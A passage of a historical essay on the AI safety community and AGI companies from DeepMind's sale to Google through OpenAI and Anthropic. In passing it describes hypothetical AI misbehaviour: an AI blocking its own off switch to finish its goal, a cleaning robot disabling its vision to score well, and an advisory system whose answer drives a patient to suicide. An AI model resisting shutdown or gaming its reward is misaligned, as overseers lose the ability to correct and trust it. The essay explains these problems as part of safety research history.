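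The founders made safety a formal condition of the sale. Google agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for weapons and that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. NZEDGE called this committee a safety and ethics review board. Google also agreed to leave DeepMind some independence and keep its headquarters in London, according to another *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography.

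No AGI builder had won terms like these before. Google had little commercial reason to offer them, but it accepted them because other buyers were interested and the founders could refuse to sell. Hassabis seems to have chosen Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power, so the sale that secured the safety conditions also removed the largest limit on how fast DeepMind could advance.

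The founders understood that their conditions had a weakness. Hassabis told Mallaby that they had wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without depending on anyone's good faith, and that this was very difficult in practice. Before the sale they could enforce their terms by walking away, but afterwards they worked for Google and could complain or resign if it broke a promise.

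### One meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Suleyman had pressed Google hardest to create the board. Its outside members included Musk, whom Hassabis had invited partly to soothe him after his failed bid, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. DeepMind's leaders described their plans, but the meeting was tense and settled nothing.

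Later that year Musk helped found a rival, OpenAI. Mallaby says Hassabis was angry because he had thought Musk and Hoffman came to the meeting in good faith, and they then used what they heard against him. DeepMind's founders had chosen people with the money and interest to understand AGI, and those people could also compete with them. A board of disinterested outsiders would have been less likely to start a rival, but it might not have understood what it heard, and Google could have ignored it more easily.

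In 2011 Legg had worried that companies would panic in secret once they took AGI seriously. That fear was now coming true in an unexpected way. The people DeepMind had invited to help keep it safe learned how seriously its leaders took AGI, and at least one of those invited decided he did not want Google alone to have it.

Google never replaced the board with one that worked, and Hassabis later lost faith in the idea. In a chapter of Mallaby's book, published in full by the magazine *Colossus* and quoted in *WilliamKiely's Shortform*, he says that "safety isn't about governance structures" and that a board would probably not do the right thing in a crisis. He was equally doubtful about a written charter, because he thought nobody could fix clear principles years in advance. The experience supports him only in part, because a board that met once, included a competitor and had no settled powers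 is poor evidence about what a better one could do.

### What changed in the company's conduct

Legg's concern had its most lasting effect on DeepMind's staff. In 2011 he had called the main obstacle cultural, and he was in a position to change the culture of at least one company. He has led a team working on technical AGI safety, and TIME reported that he raised AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

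But the interviews may not have selected for caution. Legg said he wanted to know how comfortable people were thinking beyond the current state of the art, since many found such talk "completely bonkers". That screens out people who do not believe in AGI, but not believers who are eager to build it. By 2023 about 600 employees, a quarter of the company, had joined an internal group that Legg described as people "passionate about AGI".

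He had also kept to the timetable of his 2009 blog post, with the main safety effort coming late. He told TIME that the methods for making Gemini, Google's new model, behave were nothing special, and that more interesting ones might be necessary a generation or two later. He gave researchers a 70 per cent chance of solving the problem by 2028, and still gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then. If the two were independent, the chance of having human-level AI and no solution by 2028 would be 15 per cent. They are probably not independent, but the figure roughly indicates the risk that a worried builder was prepared to accept.

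The promise about weapons lasted longer than the board, perhaps because it was easier to tell whether Google was keeping it. But Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept that promise, and by 2026 the company was selling military technology to the government.

None of this made DeepMind go more slowly. In the earlier example, ten teams have a 10 per cent chance of a safe outcome and an average wait of 20 years. If an eleventh team joins with a 50 per cent chance of making it safe, the overall chance of a safe outcome rises to nearly 14 per cent, while the expected wait falls to about 18 years. Legg could reasonably call that an improvement. If the new team's success then provokes a careless rival to enter, the chance slips to just over 13 per cent and the wait to under 17 years. And if a new owner's priorities make the careful team no safer than the others, the chance returns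 to 10 per cent but the wait stays under 17 years.

DeepMind's history lies somewhere between these cases, but nobody can say exactly where because we can't see how those years would have gone without the company. Its owner did not honour all the conditions the founders had won, and a rival appeared within two years of the sale. DeepMind also kept a safety team, which a company whose founders thought the danger absurd might never have set up.

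Tallinn and Hassabis had the most reason to defend the approach, but both have been pessimistic about it. Tallinn came to believe that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI from getting out of control. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone. In 2026 he stepped back from running DeepMind to concentrate on medical uses of AI, which left no one as well placed to hold Google to the promises it had made him in 2014.

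## The turn to mainstream machine learning, 2012 to 2016

In the 2000s, the Institute's supporters could name most of the people openly trying to build AGI, and could argue with them on a mailing list. By 2016 the most likely builders were large companies and the university groups that trained their staff. Most researchers there had never had a reason to read SL4 or LessWrong, and the Institute had little standing with them. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell pointed out this lack of standing in May 2012, a few months before a breakthrough in machine learning made it a serious problem.

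### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend the Institute to donors. He objected mainly to its plan for a Friendly AI. Even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the safety argument for the Institute's design, he put the chance of disaster from switching the machine on above 90 per cent, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

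Karnofsky thought the Institute had ignored a safer course, which was to build a tool rather than an agent. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it compares possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent carries out the action it has chosen. A tool with general intelligence could help people work out how to make an agent safe, and might make all earlier theories of Friendliness obsolete.

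Karnofsky also doubted that the builders who most needed such a theory would use it. A programmer who released an untested agent to gain power would already be ignoring ordinary caution, so he would be unlikely to adopt a theory that slowed him down. Karnofsky thought security measures would protect better against such people than raising awareness would.

He also thought that the Institute, given how enormous its claims were, should have won more impressive endorsements if it argued them well. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement by either man agreeing with the Institute's specific views, and their talks suggested that they disagreed. He added that the Institute's activities did not engage "the sort of people most likely to be crucial for building AGI".

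A lack of endorsements does not show that an argument is wrong, and it hardly matters to a group that plans to build AGI itself. It is a serious problem for a group that hopes to influence other builders, and the Institute had never quite decided which kind of group it was.

Muehlhauser conceded the point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), writing that, to his knowledge, the Institute "hasn't tried very hard to get them". His best evidence of respectability was that Russell and Norvig's textbook now spent several pages on AI risk and discussed the work of people close to the Institute. He also made a case for concern that did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them cheaply, but will not necessarily do what people want. Research could improve the odds that they do, and hardly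 anyone was doing it. A mainstream researcher could accept this argument without believing that a program would soon rewrite itself into a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), arguing that a machine that explains its plans to people raises much the same problems as an agent. A reader had supplied an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Yudkowsky also noted that most software acts without asking permission, as when a trading program places its orders. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent.

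In April 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides to be fairly wrong, because the AI of the time was very general but hardly acted on its own. Companies have since turned the same kind of model into agents that carry out long tasks, as Muehlhauser's argument about incentives would suggest.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky named Hassabis, Markram and Moshe Looks as leading people then working on self-described AGI projects. He described Looks as head of AGI research at Google. He mentioned Goertzel only as one of the writers who thought the Institute silly.

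### Deep learning and the new builders

That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won a contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. They used deep learning, in which a network of many layers of simple units adjusts the strength of its connections until its answers fit a large set of examples. Their network learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Its best five guesses missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up.

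Neural networks were decades old, but the Toronto group trained theirs on far more examples than earlier researchers had, using fast graphics chips. Their success suggested that bigger networks, more data and more computing power would bring further gains, and large companies had the most of all three. Google bought the three men's start-up in 2013. At the end of that year Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run a new laboratory, and a month later Google bought DeepMind.

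The small AGI projects had nothing comparable to show. Goertzel had asked for $25 million to build an artificial toddler, and Google paid about twenty times that for DeepMind alone. Goertzel and Wang had each designed the parts of a mind and hoped to build them with a small staff. Deep learning researchers usually built systems for one task, such as recognising speech, but their methods improved much faster.

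The new builders were also harder to reach. Goertzel had argued with the Institute for a decade because he shared its belief in AGI and moved in the same circles. Researchers at Google thought of themselves as working on vision or translation. They cared about the good opinion of their thousands of colleagues and lost nothing by ignoring a small nonprofit in Berkeley.

### From outreach to mathematics

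The Institute renamed itself MIRI at the start of 2013 and narrowed its work. It had been doing research, training people in rationality and running the Singularity Summit. It moved the training to a separate organisation and sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Californian company that teaches executives about new technology. According to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its leaders had provisionally decided in mid-2012, when they began negotiating the sale, to reduce outreach.

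MIRI (2013) explained the change that April in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. Its leaders were not sure that more publicity would achieve much. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were already doing more of it, and both had the prestige of their universities. MIRI would also do less research on strategy, because few people could do it well and academics tended to ignore it as speculative and based on assumptions they did not share. Mathematicians, however, could take up a clearly stated problem whether or not they thought it mattered to society. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

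MIRI's best-known problem of this kind came from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of formal logic can prove the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, because if it could, it could prove everything, including falsehoods. An AI that builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's conclusions are reliable could not build one that uses the same logic, so each generation would have to reason with a weaker system than the last. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle and invited mathematicians to find a way round it.

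Muehlhauser gave further reasons of his own that October in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He did not expect anyone else to do the technical work. He also thought that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build a Friendly AI. Goertzel and Wang had told him much the same about AGI in general, though MIRI meant to build with theorems. Muehlhauser also wanted the cleverest people in the world to think about strategy, and expected hard technical problems to attract them. He had started a reading group for the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and invited people from the workshops.

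The new approach brought in new people. The research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* reported that MIRI had received 227 serious applications to its workshops in about half a year. Staff had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop. About half of the 23 were researchers MIRI had previously had little or no contact with.

But mathematicians were not building AI. A logician who found a way around the Löbian obstacle had no AI project to make safer, and a Google engineer had no use for the solution. By January 2014, Muehlhauser had also found that the main attraction of mathematics was partly a drawback, because people who treated the problems as puzzles could work all day on something very close to what MIRI needed and produce nothing of value to Friendly AI. The best work came from people who asked how an AI would use the result, so he still had to persuade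 people to care about the danger.

### Whom to reach: the conversation of October 2013

Karnofsky arranged a meeting with MIRI on 27 October 2013 because he and two friends kept agreeing that its strategy was bad. The friends were Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was trying to influence the right people.

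Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching a "random AGI project" thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its machine safe. He thought a project could use such results only if its people had worked from the start with great concern for safety, far more than he saw in any existing project. He was gathering a community to do research, not to influence somebody else.

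Steinhardt disagreed that safety always had to be built in from the start. In his view, the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in a project builders can add the results. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work, "but at the cost of much more outreach", because someone has to persuade the builders before they begin.

The earlier example of ten equally matched teams shows how close this choice can be. If outreach persuades two teams to build safety in from the start, and their chance of a safe result rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the overall chance becomes 18 per cent. If a weaker technique raises the chance to only 20 per cent, but is easy enough to add late that nine teams adopt it, the overall chance becomes 19 per cent. If outreach persuades three teams to build safety in from the start, the overall chance becomes 22 per cent. Yudkowsky would have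 disputed the 20 per cent figure, because he thought one might take useful parts out of a finished AI but could probably not add a Friendly design to the whole system afterwards.

Amodei asked whether putting one of those parts into a Friendly AI would already be unsafe. As an example, he imagined that Google would sell, within 10 or 20 years, a visual system as good as the human one, based on statistical learning like that in neural networks. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use it if a well-understood procedure had done the learning and the part made no decisions. He would be much more nervous about a similar part that controlled the AI's thinking or decided how it should change itself. He also worried more about present algorithms if he pictured them running on a computer the size of the moon.

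This conceded a good deal to mainstream researchers. Much of the new work was on perception, which by Yudkowsky's account was not reckless in itself and might even produce components he could use. But other builders could use them too. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and neither he nor Yudkowsky expected such a machine to be safe.

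Yudkowsky did not yet see how important neural networks would become. He said they had lost, and Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer deep networks were different because their makers now wanted to see what was happening inside them. He still thought that researchers worked first on making a method succeed and only later on understanding it. He had once made up an example of a bank whose neural network rejected applicants with black-sounding names even though the bank had barred it from using race, and something similar had since happened. He admitted that Friendly AI would be much easier than he expected if it proved easy to see inside AI systems. Amodei thought this was the centre of their disagreement. Seeing inside a neural network was also a problem that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on.

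The group argued longest about academics. Karnofsky thought they lacked only "cause neutrality", the habit of choosing a problem by how much good it would do, and would work well on Friendly AI if somebody could interest them in it for any other reason. Yudkowsky thought they lacked several other things too, and that people who proposed solutions did not attack their own ideas the way computer security experts do. Karnofsky answered that a field can be self-critical even when its members are not, and Yudkowsky agreed that people have an incentive to criticise one another's theories. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's evidence came from Friendly AI, a subject that hardly anybody had taken seriously.

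Karnofsky concluded that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. It had to become "a field like string theory", with many brilliant people working independently. He told MIRI to spend less time on whichever academics happened to pay attention and more with Steinhardt and the AI researchers Steinhardt knew. MIRI should convince them that the danger was real and ask them to be careful and to work on the problem. Yudkowsky said he would like the plan better if he could see how everyone could come to know how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier. He thought most of the work was in building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard, and Muehlhauser warned that somebody would use that knowledge to build an unsafe one.

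They also disagreed about how readily people respond to danger. Amodei recalled that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky thought governments understood a little about biotechnology and nothing about AI. He said much of his strategy came from watching the Foresight Institute try and fail to engage academics in nanotechnology.

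Towards the end they discussed how to present a problem to academics. Amodei thought that a plain English description of the problem and the reasons to care about it would be enough, because academics know how to turn a problem into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that MIRI would have to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem before anyone else could take it up. As a test, he asked Steinhardt how to design an AI that will let people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that stops whenever it reads a one at a certain input. Yudkowsky objected that this describes the computer rather than the mind running on it. An AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks will build a shorter one if it is switched off, so it has a reason to block the off switch. After a long exchange, Steinhardt said he understood the problem but thought that researchers would have to solve several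 others first.

The exchange partly supports Yudkowsky, since a capable computer scientist had started by solving an easier problem. It also supports Amodei's case, because one conversation in English was enough to correct the mistake.

### Steinhardt's advice

Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser again in January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. Steinhardt advised starting from the harm that badly engineered systems do. He argued that machines were becoming more autonomous and people were relying on them more, so somebody had to work out how to avoid unacceptable errors. Researchers could accept this without believing anything about self-improving machines. Steinhardt himself thought the problem was really important even though he did not believe all of MIRI's claims, including a thesis that was one of the first things he had noticed on its website.

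Muehlhauser complained that AI researchers would tell him AGI was 300 years away and then admit they had never looked into it. Steinhardt thought such estimates hardly mattered to their daily work, because a researcher who can see the next fundamental problem can work on it whether AGI is 20 or 100 years away. He wanted to show people a "next core difficulty" and a way to measure progress on it, since "people tend to work on what they can evaluate".

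Muehlhauser had already drafted a paper of this kind, on trustworthy autonomous programs, but some people had been unenthusiastic because they feared it would lead researchers to work on things that were barely valuable. Steinhardt admitted a related risk, that the easier problems might require entirely different work from the harder ones. His approach would bring in many more people than Yudkowsky's, but some of them would spend their careers on problems that did not matter much, while Yudkowsky's very few recruits would all work on what he thought essential.

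In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI chose to cut its outreach further and put more into technical research. It left most of the persuading to the centres at Oxford and Cambridge, the new Future of Life Institute at MIT, and Russell.

### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. He argued that people might get only one chance to control a superintelligent machine, so they had to work out how before anyone built one. He examined ways of limiting what such a machine could do and ways of shaping its goals, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. He asked for more people to study the problem and for builders to cooperate, because a close race would tempt them to neglect safety. He also wanted builders to accept early that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity.

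Goertzel had complained in 2010 that nobody had set out the argument properly. *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, set it out in full. Elon Musk recommended the book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But the book gave machine learning researchers little to work on in their own labs. Andrew Ng, who led research at the Chinese company Baidu, said the following spring that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

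In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with Tallinn and others, brought the two sides together at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. No journalists were present. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Bostrom attended, as did Hanson and Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky years before. Steinhardt, Musk and DeepMind's three founders also came, along with leading academics such as Russell and Thomas Dietterich, the president of the main association of AI researchers. Sutskever, one of the Toronto three, came from Google.

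The institute then published an open letter that thousands of people signed, including Hinton, LeCun and Norvig. The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer document listed research topics. Some concerned the near future, such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, how to prove that a program meets its specification, and how to tell whether the specification is right. Others concerned the same problems in machines that might become far more capable than people.

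The letter did not mention human extinction. A builder could sign it without admitting that his own work was dangerous, and signing committed him to nothing, since nobody had asked him to slow down. But the letter helped younger researchers who wanted to work on safety and feared looking like cranks, because they could now point to the field's most respected researchers.

Within days, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. Participants in the 2011 minicamp had imagined spending the same sum on a hundred papers to win over AI researchers. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and in July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 of them, mostly at universities but also including MIRI. The average grant was under $200,000, which was small compared with what companies were spending on deep learning, but enough to pay a graduate student or two to work on safety.

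### Two research agendas

MIRI had also changed its vocabulary. Its technical agenda, released around the time of the conference, described "aligned" systems, meaning ones whose goals match what people want. One reader of *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, found claims about AI more plausible than before, partly because they no longer used words such as "friendly" and "unfriendly", which had made them sound silly. Most of the agenda was still theory about ideal reasoners, far from what Google or Facebook was building.

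Amodei, by then at Google, and Steinhardt published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016 with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They wrote that researchers could discuss accidents without bringing in extreme scenarios, and used the example of an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

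A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round, and nobody has told it that vases matter. If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. Its owner cannot check every decision, such as whether an object on the floor is rubbish or a lost phone, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. While trying out new ways to clean, it must not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

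For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed existing work and suggested experiments that a student could begin at once. To study side effects, for example, a researcher could put a program in a simple simulated room, tell it to move a block, and see whether it learned to avoid breaking vases that its instructions did not mention. To study learning from little feedback, a researcher could show a program its score only a tenth of the time and compare it with one that always saw its score.

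A month later, MIRI published "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The paper assumed that powerful AI would resemble the machine learning of the time, which was a large change from MIRI's earlier plans. Some of its eight problems were close to those in "Concrete Problems", including how to limit a system's side effects and how to give it goals about the world instead of about its own sensors. Others made sense only for much more capable machines. These included how people could judge the work of a system that knew more than they did, how to get a task done without the system pursuing it to an extreme, and how to remove its incentive to resist being switched off. The paper also kept the problem that Yudkowsky had put to Steinhardt.

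Taylor and her colleagues asked researchers to do theory for machines that did not yet exist, so researchers had to care about those machines already. Amodei, Steinhardt and their colleagues asked them only to take an interest in faults they could reproduce in their own labs. Researchers could publish the results at the usual conferences, and colleagues who thought AGI was 300 years away would still see the point of the work.

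In 2010 a commenter had told Goertzel that continuing his work was morally equivalent to the Holocaust, and a builder who accepted that could only stop. "Concrete Problems" instead placed the fault in the robot's design, which the people who built such things were best placed to correct. This was the respectable work that one of Dai's readers had asked for in 2012.

Amodei had predicted in 2013 that a clear description in English would be enough, and he was largely right. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. This directly addressed the problem of learning from occasional feedback. By 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review*, AI safety had grown from the pet concern of "a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable, well-funded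 field.

Yudkowsky's worries held up too. The method behind the backflip later helped companies turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use, so the safety research sped up the work it was meant to make safer. Yudkowsky still thought the field's solutions would fail on much more capable machines. Researchers who worked on the five problems no longer had to ask whether anyone should be building AGI at all. "Concrete Problems" had six authors. Three worked at Google when it appeared, and Schulman worked at OpenAI, which had opened six months earlier with the aim of building AGI, so the builders were now paying for some of the safety research.

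## Joining, founding and opposing AI companies, 2015 to 2026

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public because of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a post by a LessWrong member, reprints it with many others.

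Builders had long used the race argument as a reason not to slow down. Altman used it as a reason to enter the race.

### A rival to Google

Altman filled in the plan over the next month. The project would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases. Musk replied "Agree on all" on 24 June. He had therefore already agreed to help set up a competitor when he hosted DeepMind's oversight board at SpaceX about two months later.

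According to Hagey, Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, also turned Altman towards ambitious projects such as AI with his complaints about technological stagnation, and the two men talked about DeepMind's progress.

OpenAI opened as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would look hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. That same day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Its founders had justified OpenAI as a safer alternative, but it was bidding against DeepMind for staff before it had published anything.

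OpenAI's founders worried more about one company controlling advanced AI than about nobody being able to control it. In February 2016 Musk told a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, another founder, proposed telling a journalist that many AIs of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a monopoly, but if nobody knows how to control such machines, there would be many uncontrolled machines instead of one.

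Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many LessWrong members read, had raised similar objections within a week of the launch, and in January 2016 somebody sent his post to Musk. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told his colleagues that Alexander was worried about a hard takeoff. If one occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less as AI came closer, but he wanted to keep sharing everything for the time being, saying it helped with recruitment.

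### Safety researchers take the jobs

In 2012 the Institute's supporters had wondered how to reach a few dozen researchers who might build AGI. Now OpenAI, which intended to build it, was offering jobs to people who already believed the warnings. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had attended a 2015 dinner where Altman discussed starting the lab, and both later worked there. Holden Karnofsky, who had told MIRI to spend more time with AI researchers, was by then running Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

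Amodei had a technical reason to be there, because his safety research required a more capable machine. He and Christiano were developing the method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. To teach a machine anything about human values, they needed one that could talk. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values".

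Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes what followed. Amodei's teams worked on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and adjustable connections. He wanted to use 10,000 specialised chips at once for GPT-3, at a time when doctoral students at the best American universities thought ten a luxury. Some colleagues preferred to increase the number in smaller steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the largest model it could as fast as possible but delay releasing it, so that the company would have a lead over less careful rivals and time to make the model safe.

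A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 writes in the retrospective *What just happened?* that, as they understand it, Christiano opposed the strategy internally. The strategy could work only if OpenAI kept its lead and used that lead for safety. But Amodei and his colleagues published the scaling laws in January 2020, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 that June. Amodei had a great deal of influence over the model's size but much less over when customers would get it. DeepMind's founders had been in a similar position after selling to Google.

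ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, also grew partly out of safety work. Its direct predecessor was WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and a member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". The researcher who joined in 2021 remembers a colleague saying that WebGPT was safety research because a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several people who cared about safety worked on WebGPT for similar reasons.

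Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because OpenAI could have got much the same product by training the model on examples of good conversations. *What just happened?* offers evidence against this. People comparing answers for OpenAI preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than a hundred times larger trained without it. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which according to the same researcher had no RLHF, gave fairly unhinged answers. This suggests that RLHF made the models pleasant enough for the public to use, but it doesn't show how long the industry would have needed to find another method.

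### Anthropic

Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues, including safety researchers, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they did not trust Altman. Some of them had complained to board members that he let people believe they had a say in decisions he had already made, including the release of GPT-3. Altman had himself founded OpenAI because he did not trust Google with AGI. Hao reports that the group that left also felt they had little time, and one of them told her, "we're on a clock". Their own scaling laws implied that the leading models would keep getting more expensive, so a group that wanted to compete had to start soon.

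Anthropic also raised money from the community. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were among its first investors. About a year later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of the cause, bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk. He also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

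Tallinn discussed his own investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, and went ahead. In 2025 he defended a policy of investing in AI and giving the proceeds to safety work. He wrote that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had refused, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic instead. The shares also act as a hedge, because they become valuable if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs donations. The argument that others would have invested anyway is much more convincing for Anthropic than it would have been for DeepMind, which had struggled to find investors ten years earlier. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback, and he thought sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit.

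Anthropic's early conduct partly met its supporters' hopes. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. This was expensive, since ChatGPT took the market in the winter of 2022–23. In March 2023, when it had begun to release Claude, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A month later, journalists obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told investors that it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

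Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, had believed that the company had a policy of not pushing the frontier forward. Some employees later told a LessWrong member that this had been a working priority for a time but never a commitment.

### The case for working inside

In August 2022 Alexander published "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He opened by imagining a world where oil companies and environmental campaigners go to the same parties, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg gets bored of protest and becomes a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety was like this, because two of the largest safety teams worked at the companies doing most to advance AI, and people worried about safety had founded all three leading AI companies.

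He nevertheless advised against turning on them. The companies paid for good safety research and gave researchers access to their newest models, and they might stop doing both if the researchers attacked them. Most people in AI were neutral or friendly towards safety, and a campaign against their work might make them see safety researchers the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might agree to hold back dangerous results or help draft regulation, and Hassabis had sometimes said he might slow down when superintelligence was close.

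Alexander's main argument was that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm those capable of shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he argued, companies such as Facebook would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044, dates he said he had made up.

The answer depends on how much each extra year of safety research improves the odds. Suppose an AGI built in 2040 would have a 30 per cent chance of turning out well if OpenAI built it and a 20 per cent chance if Facebook did. If each further year of research adds two percentage points, Facebook's chance reaches 28 per cent by 2044, and the campaign has done slight harm. If each year adds three points, it reaches 32 per cent, and the campaign has helped. Alexander acknowledged that the real choice might be between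 2030 and 2060, in which case even a rather careless builder might benefit from thirty years of other people's research.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, adds that the two groups of AI researchers are close philosophically as well as socially. Both want a technological utopia and think AI is the best tool for building it, whereas coal companies and environmentalists share no such aim. This may be why the early community found it natural to work with AI builders even while predicting that the builders would kill everyone.

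Another defence of joining AI companies, made by a commenter on LessWrong in 2025, is that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the companies will hire people who do not worry. He thought that losing a few recruits would delay the companies only a little but might greatly change who makes the decisions. This resembles Legg's position in 2008 that a builder who takes the danger seriously is better than one who doesn't. The argument applies well to ordinary engineers, whom a company can replace, but badly to the people who discovered scaling laws or led GPT-3, since replacing them might have taken years.

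People inside the companies also had to be willing to object. *What just happened?* recounts how its writer found that he had voted strongly against an old LessWrong post criticising the community's reluctance to speak against AI companies, probably because he feared that the community would alienate OpenAI. He also looked for public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years when Christiano worked there, and found none. Another former OpenAI employee, who had moved to DeepMind in 2019, wrote that people with inside knowledge and a poor opinion of OpenAI felt unable to speak freely.

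One safeguard for people who join an AI company is to decide beforehand what would make them leave. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2021 says he wrote a list of such conditions, including a severe or wilful breach of the company's safety policy and misleading the public about it. He promised himself that his pay and the donations he had pledged would not count as reasons to stay. Other LessWrong members asked what could count as a breach when the company was free to rewrite the policy, as it had done. That is a good question, but a written list still makes a person harder to gradually lead astray.

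Members of the AI risk community continued to join AI companies. In 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character, a kind of job that did not exist for safety researchers in 2012.

### The charge of acceleration

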